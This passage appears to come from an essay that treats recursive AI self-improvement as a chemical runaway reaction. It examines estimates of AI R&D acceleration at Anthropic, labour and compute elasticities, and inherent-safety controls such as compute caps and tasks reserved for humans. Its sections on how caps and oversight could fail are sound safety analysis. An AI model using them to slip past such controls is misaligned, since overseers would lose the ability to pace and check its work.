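When λ exceeds β, the equation has the same form as the one for a reaction that loses no heat. A rise of 1/(λ − β) in the natural logarithm of A corresponds to a temperature rise of RT²/E. If λ − β is 0.1, software must get about 22,000 times better before its improvement speeds up as much as the reaction in the earlier example does when warmed by 10 K from 350 K.

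Cooling has no equally close counterpart in AI research. Semenov's mixture can settle at the lower crossing of its two curves. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the help from better AI and the growing difficulty of research are straight lines with slopes λ and β. They start together at today's level of A and then separate, so they have no second crossing where the process could settle.

Crossing the threshold also produces no visible event. At a difference of −0.01, the tenth doubling takes about 6% longer than the first, and at +0.01 it takes about 6% less, so a chart of progress would look nearly the same in both cases. A monitor has to estimate λ and β to infer which side of the threshold a laboratory is on, and both may change when AI learns to do a kind of work that only people could do before.

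The formula also treats AI as interchangeable copies. A better model may do research that no number of weaker copies could do, in which case useful labour grows faster than A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* represents such relationships with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% better software yields 1.5% more useful labour, the condition becomes 1.5 · λ > β. The paper multiplies the elasticities around each feedback loop in this way, and whether AI progress accelerates overall depends on those products.

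### Estimates of r

A rough calculation from existing data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* indicates that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This result is less dramatic than Forethought's central estimate, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because Forethought considers a future in which AI does all the relevant work, and people still do some of it today.

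Estimates of r have several weaknesses. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they infer it from how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same score, and the result depends on the test and the size of the training run. They also have to rely on data from research done by people, which may be a poor guide to research done by AI.

Growth in computing power can also make r look too high. Suppose software capability, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments all doubled every year. Someone who overlooked the growth in computing power would conclude that r = 1, which is right at the threshold. But if labour accounts for 55% of the contribution and computing power for 45%, as in one common model, then r at fixed computing power is only 0.55, far below the threshold.

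### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

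Anthropic also supplied scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and received no access to them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

The public part of the analysis rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into a single score. The research group Epoch AI designed the original. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, with these results:

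| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

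METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Bot Mutiny doesn't report which explanation METR prefers. The first would considerably weaken the case for a doubling.

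Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Unreleased models also help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum commentator who redrew METR's chart found that the data also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, but accepts that a jump alone doesn't fit.

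A steeper line could also have causes other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI examined four public measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A change in how people train models can therefore steepen a progress curve as much as the change METR measured at Anthropic.

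METR therefore looked for the cause in other data. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

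The public cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full would not have settled the matter either.

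*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) emphasises METR's close ties to the industry and describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. These are reasons to treat the estimate with care, but a company that wanted a flattering number would not obviously choose a doubling, which is roughly the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy.

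The result applies to well-specified tasks, in which a computer or a person can clearly mark an answer right or wrong. Research also involves choosing what to try, which is harder to score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow from broad capabilities because AI might become much better at tests of AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. The tests are also becoming less useful as models approach the top scores. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR evaluation of public models published two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

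### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling of effective compute a year, for a total of two. To reach four doublings a year while training runs grow at the old rate, software must contribute three, triple its earlier rate. If software had contributed twice as much as training runs to the original two doublings, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration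 and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step concerns experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so software progress depends on both. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

software progress = constant × labour^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute follows its old path, software progress doubles only when labour rises fourfold, and triples only when labour rises ninefold.

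Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring used to add enough labour to offset this, but it can't easily speed up to match. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour just to maintain the new pace, which Anthropic had already kept up for months. Cotra therefore estimates a labour uplift of perhaps ten times, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

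The uplift means that researchers do everything ten times faster. Ten times as many employees would achieve less, since people have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others finish. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The arithmetic magnifies errors in the starting figure. The next table repeats the first two steps for the values METR would not have found surprising, again assuming that software contributes between one and two times as much as training runs.

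| Overall acceleration | Required acceleration in software | Required labour uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR's uncertainty of a little over a factor of two in the overall pace thus becomes a factor of about twelve in the labour uplift. Ten is a reasonable central estimate under Cotra's assumptions, but the index alone can't rule out an uplift of only two or three.

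Thomas Kwa, also at METR, had started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a simple model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on whether coding can replace other research work. If it can't, researchers have little reason to spend more time on code, so AI must have made coding much faster to explain the eightfold output, by about 23 times in one of Kwa's cases. That frees time for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If coding is a good substitute, researchers shift nearly all their time to it, so a speed-up of about four is enough to explain the same output, and the uplift is about 3.1.

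Kwa's larger worry is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. The uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if we correct for that with a rough factor from an earlier experiment and assume that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that contributes little.

Kwa's figure of 2.8 and Cotra's figure of ten are for different months, and Anthropic had better models by October. Kwa also left out AI's help with reading, planning and writing. Even so, a rise from about three to ten within a few months would be very fast, which is a reason to suspect that one of Cotra's inputs is too high or that something besides labour contributed.

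### How much of the speed-up comes from computing power

Research compute is the obvious candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which is close to Cotra's:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI helps researchers produce more ideas and code, experiments to test them become more valuable, so the laboratory has a strong reason to provide more computing power. Suppose AI multiplies labour by three and the company responds by tripling research compute relative to its old trend. Software progress then rises by a factor of 3^0.55 × 3^0.45, or three. Labour alone would have raised it by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8.

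On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this rise and research compute 45%. Tadepalli gets a share below half by applying that split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, which leaves 44% for the direct effect of AI labour. METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration doesn't refute the objection, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

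Comments from Anthropic staff make the mechanism plausible. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Running more experiments takes more computing power, unless the new ones are smaller.

The objection also changes Cotra's result. If research compute rose in step with labour, tripling the growth of software needs a threefold labour uplift, not the ninefold uplift in Cotra's second step. Threefold is close to Kwa's 2.8, though this may be a coincidence. Either way, the tenfold estimate depends heavily on research compute having stayed near its old trend, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

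The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that research compute rose in proportion to labour. Chips are expensive, and laboratories also need them to train models and serve customers. If labour rose fourfold and research compute only doubled relative to trend, labour would account for 71% of their combined effect, and AI for about 57% of the whole acceleration. Without any additional research compute, METR's figure of 80% would still hold.

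Someone defending METR's figure could also reply that AI caused the extra spending on experiments, so the effects of that spending should count as AI's. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it is less useful for a monitor who wants to know what would happen if research compute stopped growing faster than before. In the example with a threefold rise in both, software progress would drop from three times the old rate to 1.8 times, and overall progress would drop, by Cotra's first step, from twice the old rate to about 1.4 times.

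Measuring only AI's contribution can also hide how fast a laboratory's research is moving. Kwa describes a company whose research compute grows eightfold in two years while its labour uplift reaches 3.5. AI labour alone would double the pace of research, but combined with the growth in compute it would make research 5.1 times as fast.

Better data would narrow this dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish the share of AI research that AI performs and how they allocate their computing power. If laboratories reported research compute monthly, separately from training compute, outsiders could use those figures in place of Tadepalli's assumption.

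### What a doubled pace implies about r

Even a doubling caused entirely by AI would not prove that r is above 1. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, then r is 0.8. If AI then raises research labour tenfold, software progress immediately becomes 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times as fast. But once AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, each further doubling of software takes 7% longer than the last. In this example, most of the acceleration comes from AI taking over work that people used to do, which can happen only once.

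Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. If METR's report is right, AI is already speeding up research much more, and improving faster, than Davidson expected. Davidson treats this as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Continued acceleration depends on a chain in which a better model supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces a still better model, with computing power held fixed.

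A high labour uplift strengthens the first link, because it means a given improvement in AI produced more labour than people had assumed. The later links remain uncertain. If much of the acceleration came from running more experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the chain is weaker at fixed computing power than the overall pace suggests.

Forecasters have nevertheless tended to guess too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and criticises METR's team for not expecting a substantial acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The slowing case with r at 0.8 is therefore possible, but a poor basis for planning.

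### The missing upper bound

A chemical engineer who has measured a mixture's adiabatic temperature rise can bound the worst case without knowing how fast the reaction goes. If the rise is 30 K, the mixture can heat itself by no more than that, even if cooling fails completely, because the reaction stops when the reactant runs out.

The equation for software has no such limit. The term A^(−β) makes further progress harder but never stops it. One could add a ceiling by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/Amax), just as a reaction's rate falls as it uses up its reactant, but no one has measured Amax.

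The ceiling on software improvement has a large effect on the worst case. Suppose λ − β is +0.3. If software can improve by only three more factors of ten, or about ten doublings, growth becomes at most eight times as fast as at the start. If it can improve by twelve factors of ten, as Forethought guesses, growth could become roughly 4,000 times as fast before reaching the ceiling. The time that experiments and training runs take would probably limit growth sooner, but the equation doesn't include this constraint.

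The first step of Stoessel's scheme is to rate the possible severity of a runaway, which is not yet known for AI research. Evidence that the loop is currently weak might lower the estimated probability of a runaway, but it would not put the process in the harmless category.

Chemists measure the activation energy in a rate law by keeping the composition the same and changing only the temperature. At an AI laboratory, the number of staff, the computing power and the quality of the AI tools have all risen together, so several combinations of λ, β and the exponent for compute can fit the same history. A company could estimate some of these parameters separately by holding research compute constant for a group of projects while their AI tools improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists quantities that companies could feasibly measure and publish, but even a full set would describe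 only the range of AI capability already reached. A chemical engineer who knew this little about a mixture's total energy would start by limiting how much of it could react at once, rather than rely on predicting its behaviour.

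## Designing the process so that it cannot run away

The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz coined the term "inherent safety" for avoiding a hazard instead of controlling it. He wanted plant designers to ask whether a process needed a hazard at all before they followed the usual practice of adding equipment to control it. The idea gained support after a 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, where hot cyclohexane leaked from an oxidation plant and ignited. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that such plants held so much flammable liquid because only a small part of it reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated.

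### Kletz's principles

Dennis Hendershot, writing in CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, groups the ways of doing this under four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous material. The methyl isocyanate that leaked at Bhopal in India in 1984 was an intermediate product, and storing such chemicals was convenient but not necessary. After the disaster many companies cut their stocks drastically. Substituting means using something safer. Helium purifiers used to pass the gas over very cold carbon, which could soak up stray oxygen and explode. Silica gel is a safer substitute because it cannot burn, though it works less well.

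Moderating means using a hazardous material in a milder form. In 1867, Alfred Nobel made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert powder, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) counts as an early inherently safer design. Simplifying means leaving fewer ways for the process to go wrong. Chilworth Technology, a process-safety firm, describes a feed tank that holds exactly enough reactant for one batch and overflows back to storage if someone overfills it. An operator would have to fill and empty the tank many times to overcharge the reactor.

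Engineers rank inherent safety measures above passive, active and procedural ones. Passive measures work without anyone or anything having to act, active ones need a device to respond, and procedural ones need a person to follow instructions. Kletz compares ways of dealing with fire. Someone or something has to turn on a water spray, and its valves may not open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. A material that doesn't burn has none of these weaknesses. Hendershot writes that inherent safety is so fundamental to the design that nobody can defeat it "without changing the process".

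Hendershot also describes the limits of designing out hazards. A change that reduces one hazard may increase another, and sometimes the dangerous property is the useful one, as with petrol, which has to burn.

### Feeding a reaction slowly

The standard design for reactions that give off a lot of heat is semibatch operation, in which operators load one reactant and gradually feed in the other. *A Checklist for Inherently Safer Chemical Reaction Process Design and Operation* (2004), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, recommends finding a temperature at which the reaction is very fast, then feeding slowly enough for each portion to react almost on arrival. The feed rate then controls how quickly the reaction releases heat. If something fails, operators stop the feed, and little of the added reactant remains in the vessel to keep reacting. The checklist also recommends a physical limit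 on the feed, such as a narrow pipe, so that nobody can add the reactant too quickly.

The amount of unreacted material depends on how fast the reaction is compared with the feed. Suppose the reaction consumes the fed reactant in proportion to the amount present, with a rate constant k, and a steady feed lasts for a time tf. Accumulation peaks at the end of feeding, at

Xac = (1 − exp(−Da)) / Da, with Da = k · tf

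The Damköhler number (Da) here is the feeding time divided by the average time a molecule takes to react. If the two times are equal, 63% of the reactant is still unreacted when feeding ends. The unreacted share falls to about 25% if feeding takes four times as long as the average reaction time, and to 10% if it takes ten times as long.

In the earlier example, operators loaded everything at once at 80 °C, and the worst-case temperature was 180 °C. With 25% accumulation it becomes

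MTSR = 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 105 °C

From 105 °C the decomposition takes 24 hours to reach its maximum rate, compared with 11 minutes from 180 °C. The chemistry and total heat are unchanged, but if the solvent is toluene, the process moves from Stoessel's class 5 to the edge of class 2. Slower feeding makes the batch longer, but an engineer who wanted some margin could feed about 2.5 times more slowly still. That would reduce accumulation to 10% and the worst-case temperature to 90 °C, and give operators more than three days before the decomposition reached its maximum rate.

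### The danger of feeding too cold

A nervous operator might also lower the temperature, which is usually a mistake because the reaction slows while the feed continues at the same rate, so unreacted material builds up. The table uses the feed rate of the 25% case and an assumed activation energy of 100 kJ/mol for the intended reaction.

| Process temperature | Accumulation | Worst-case temperature | Time to maximum rate from there |
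|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 78% | 138 °C | about 2 hours |
| 70 °C | 53% | 123 °C | about 6 hours |
| 80 °C | 25% | 105 °C | 24 hours |
| 90 °C | 10% | 100 °C | about 36 hours |
| 110 °C | 2% | 112 °C | about 14 hours |

Running the reactor 20 °C cooler makes the worst case 33 °C hotter. The safest temperature in the table is 90 °C. Above that, the hotter starting point raises the worst-case temperature more than the smaller accumulation lowers it. *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* describes the same S-shaped relationship for reactions that are slow or release a lot of heat, and derives a criterion for finding its lowest point.

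CCPS's *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2018) describes how a British dye factory overcooled a batch in this way in 1996. Operators had made hundreds of batches by feeding an acid into a 2.3 m³ reactor by hand over about five hours, at 30 to 40 °C. This time the mixture overheated to almost 50 °C early on, so they stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, and resumed feeding at that temperature. By the end, about 30% of the acid had accumulated unreacted. The temperature then rose beyond what the cooling could control, and the reactor exploded. Its top landed 150 metres away, but nobody was hurt. Later tests and simulations indicated that the accumulated acid might not have been enough to cause the explosion by itself, and that a steam leak into the jacket may have supplied the rest of the heat.

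Poor mixing, like cold, makes the fed reactant accumulate. *Thermally Safe Operation of a Semibatch Reactor for Liquid-Liquid Reactions* (Steensma and Westerterp, 1991) examines liquids that don't dissolve in each other, where the fed reactant has to cross the surface of droplets before it can react. If it crosses more slowly than it is fed, it builds up.

In a German plant in 1993, the stirrer was off during the whole feed. AIChE's *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018) reports that the batch normally needed cooling, but this time it needed steam heating to stay at about 80 °C. Then someone started the stirrer. The separate layers mixed, the temperature passed 160 °C, a different reaction began, and a relief valve released 10 m³ of the contents over the neighbourhood.

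Semibatch operation reduces the number of things that must work, but it still relies on one active safeguard, an interlock that automatically closes the feed valve if the cooling or the stirrer fails. In the worked example, if the cooling fails halfway through the feed and the interlock closes the valve, the unreacted material already in the vessel could heat the mixture to about 102 °C. If the feed continues, the other half of the reactant also enters and the worst case is about 152 °C, from which the decomposition peaks in less than an hour.

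*On the divergence criterion for runaway detection* (Copelli, Torretta and colleagues, 2013) credits the chemists Hugo and Steinbach with making low accumulation a formal criterion in 1985. A process that meets this criterion is productive as well as safe, because the reactant turns into product about as fast as it is added. Companies have still moved to processes with more accumulation. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes a plant whose managers had changed from semibatch to full batch production before its runaway.

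### Research compute as the feed

An AI laboratory that wanted to copy this design would need an input that research cannot do without and that the laboratory can turn down. AI labour is a poor choice because the loop itself produces it. Research compute looks better. Someone at the company already decides how many chips go to experiments, and in the software loop the chips come from outside. (In the slower chip loops, AI would eventually enlarge its own supply.)

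Whether metering compute would hold back progress depends on how well labour can stand in for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A general formula is

software progress = (0.55 · L^ρ + 0.45 · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is research labour and C is research compute, each as a multiple of its starting level. At σ = 1 this becomes Greenblatt's labour-compute formula, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. The table holds compute fixed and raises labour.

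| σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times | 6.6 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 12.6 times | none |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 35 times | none |

At σ = 0.5, fixed compute would work much like a narrow feed pipe, and even millions of AI researchers could not push progress above 2.2 times its starting pace. At σ = 1 there is no such limit. Between these values there is a limit, but it can be too high to help, such as 24 times the starting pace at σ = 0.8. To rely on this limit, a monitor would need evidence that σ is well below 1.

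A cap can also prevent self-acceleration without imposing a ceiling. At σ = 1, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, a 46% increase, which may not be enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If those estimates count labour and compute together, fixing compute multiplies them by 0.55, which gives about 0.7 to 1.0. Progress would still speed up a great deal when AI took over the work, but it would then probably slow down.

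### Evidence on the elasticity

The only direct estimates come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The paper examines how these companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, compute and employees are probably substitutes.

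Using raw computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's leading models. Those models have grown so fast that one such experiment now costs more, even though computing power has become cheaper. With this adjustment, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

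So the same 27 data points support both the top and the bottom of the table, depending on what counts as an experiment. Both calculations assume that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. That ratio comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the results. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this, and note that neither calculation is obviously right. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs changed its answer, which should not have happened if it were correctly specified.

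Whitfill and Wu also work out the condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, it depends only on the returns to research labour, not on research compute. If σ is below 1, each software improvement must make the next one easier to find. If that were true, people could have set off an explosion without AI, which they consider implausible.

Cotra inferred from METR's findings at Anthropic that software there was improving at 2 to 3 times its old rate, which allows a rough check. If the elasticity σ is 0.5 and research compute stays on trend, the rate can be at most 2.2 times the old one. A figure clearly above that would mean that research compute had grown faster than before or that σ is higher than 0.5. Anthropic's compute figures could help determine which, but they are not public.

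Laboratories with little compute offer another kind of evidence. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet open models, many from companies with so little compute, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in May 2026, by an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. This small gap may understate how much compute matters, because companies that follow can learn from the leader's publications and train on the outputs of its models, and if every laboratory had a compute cap there would be no leader to copy.

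Other evidence suggests that compute matters more. According to Epoch AI, much of what researchers measure as software progress may come from a few changes that bring larger gains in larger training runs. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute roughly halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Research by people depends on compute too, so a cap on compute would slow progress somewhat even if it did not prevent a runaway.

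The compute that runs AI researchers can be capped separately from the compute for their experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) holds the first kind and the number of human researchers constant, and still finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, because better software lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. The model leaves out experiments, so the true chance of such acceleration could be a good deal lower if both kinds of compute were capped.

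### How a cap on compute could fail

Better software could also let the same chips run more experiments. If an experiment that took 1,000 chips now takes 500, a cap on chips no longer limits the number of experiments. Both inputs to the formula then grow together, and the ceiling of 2.2 disappears even at σ = 0.5. Whitfill and Wu point out that this may not happen, because a laboratory uses the same improvements to make its leading models effectively larger, so an experiment near that scale still needs as many chips as before. But a laboratory under a cap could choose to leave its leading models as they are and use the freed chips to run more experiments.

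A cap on research compute may also create an equivalent of accumulation. Suppose AI raises labour tenfold while a laboratory freezes its research compute for a year, and the company keeps buying chips for other purposes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If the company's research compute jumped by that factor when the freeze ended, progress would rise from 2.0 to 5.2 times the starting pace at σ = 0.5, and from 3.5 to 6.1 times at σ = 1. The cap therefore slows progress most at σ = 0.5, where lifting it also causes the larger jump. Untested ideas that AI had produced during the freeze would add to the jump. As with the cold reactor in the dye factory, the danger comes when the restraint ends, so a laboratory would need to raise its cap in small steps.

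If the cap is only a budget rule, it is procedural, and employees could get around it by booking experiments as customer service. A separate group of machines, with a fixed number of chips and no connection to the rest, is closer to the narrow feed pipe. A rule that covered only final training runs would have missed about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, on the estimate above.

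Laboratories also don't own most of the relevant hardware. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. A cap at a few companies would leave those chips available to anyone with the researchers and models to use them.

No government has yet imposed such a cap. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, ask policymakers to consider ways to pace the growth of automated AI research, more oversight of the data centres that carry it out, and tools for checking that companies keep to any agreement. They also want options for pausing particular research workloads in an emergency, but they don't propose a fixed limit on research compute. They say the evidence is mixed on whether compute is a bottleneck at all.

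### Counterparts of the other principles

Substitution would mean using AI systems that cannot do the dangerous thing. Whether a narrower system is safer depends on what it leaves out. The feedback loop needs only the ability to improve AI, so the worst substitute would be a system that was brilliant at that and poor at everything else. A model that was good at medicine and bad at AI research would be inherently safer, but it would also have to be bad at much of programming and mathematics, which are among the main things customers pay for. As in Hendershot's petrol example, the property that makes the product dangerous also makes it useful.

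A laboratory could instead restrict AI to research tasks with little room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel already reaches 50% of the possible efficiency, no amount of AI labour can more than double its efficiency. Such a task resembles a reaction with a small adiabatic temperature rise, because the worst case can be calculated without knowing how fast the process will run. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, for roughly this sort of work, and it cut the training time of language models by 1%. DeepMind did not build AlphaEvolve as a safety measure, however, and other laboratory work has no such obvious ceiling.

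Moderation would mean diluting AI's work with human steps. Tadepalli's model shows how powerful this could be. It divides research into tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, the human tasks hold back the total, to

maximum research effort = human-only effort × h^(−1/(1 − s))

where h is the share of tasks left to people and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Reserving half of all tasks for people limits research effort to about 6 times what the same staff could do alone. Reserving a quarter allows 35 times, and a tenth allows about 370 times. With a fixed share, the model cannot produce self-sustaining acceleration at all, however efficient the software becomes.

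That makes reserved tasks a better candidate for inherent safety than a cap on compute, at least in principle. But it is hard to ensure that humans keep doing them. A researcher who approves an AI system's proposals all day without reading them is not really doing the task. Laboratories are also leaving more of the work to AI. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

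Smaller increments between models would be the closest match to slow feeding. People would have to assess each model before the next one starts work. If assessment takes four months and a new model joins the research every month, the abilities added by four models are always in use before people have finished assessing them. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which would require a measure of capability that developers could not easily game. A simpler version would copy Chilworth's feed tank by giving an AI research agent only enough compute for one experiment and no way to refill its own allowance.

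### Costs and resistance

All these measures slow down useful work as well as dangerous work. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and they consider delay a real drawback. Research on making AI safe also needs experiments, so a cap without an exception for it could slow the development of safeguards. But an exception would give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed power to restrain research could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. Competition makes voluntary limits fragile, since a laboratory that adopts them alone may simply fall behind those that don't.

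The chemical industry's experience suggests that good designs spread slowly even when they save money. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that could halve the cost of distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, because distillation was a small part of the cost of a new plant and no project manager wanted to risk delaying the whole plant for that saving. Kletz suggested that companies install one or two units each and cover the risk centrally.

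Inherent safety is also cheapest before the plant is built. Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) records that in February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to stop requiring existing chemical facilities to analyse safer alternatives. New processes would still need the analysis. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reports that industry had argued such reviews are much more useful for new designs than for installed equipment. A similar argument from AI laboratories would be weaker. Their chips and buildings are expensive, but they reorganise their research with every new model, and they can limit compute or autonomy without rebuilding their facilities.

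A laboratory that held research compute constant for one group to estimate λ and β would also be following Kletz's advice on a small scale, provided that it compensated the group for any progress it lost. The trial would supply the missing evidence on σ too. If AI gave the group ten times its old labour and its pace of progress levelled off at about twice the old one, the cap on compute would be worth extending. If the pace reached three or four times the old one and kept rising, the laboratory would know that it needed to limit something other than compute.

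## Choosing early-warning signals

A slow feed limits how much unreacted material can build up, but pumps and stirrers still fail, and operators then need a warning while they can still act. Engineers have tried for decades to recognise a runaway from ordinary thermometer readings. An alarm that responds to the first small sign also goes off when nothing is wrong, so operators stop trusting it, but an alarm that waits for clear evidence may leave them too little time. People monitoring AI research face the same trade-off and have far fewer readings to work with.

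### From a fixed temperature to Hub and Jones's test

The simplest alarm goes off at a fixed temperature. It is cheap and easy to install, as Zaldivar and Strozzi acknowledge in their patent for a more elaborate method, *On-line early warning detection system of runaway initiation using chaos theory techniques*. But someone has to know the right limit beforehand, so this alarm is little use against unexpected dangers. It also can't distinguish a reactor holding steady just below the limit from one about to shoot past it.

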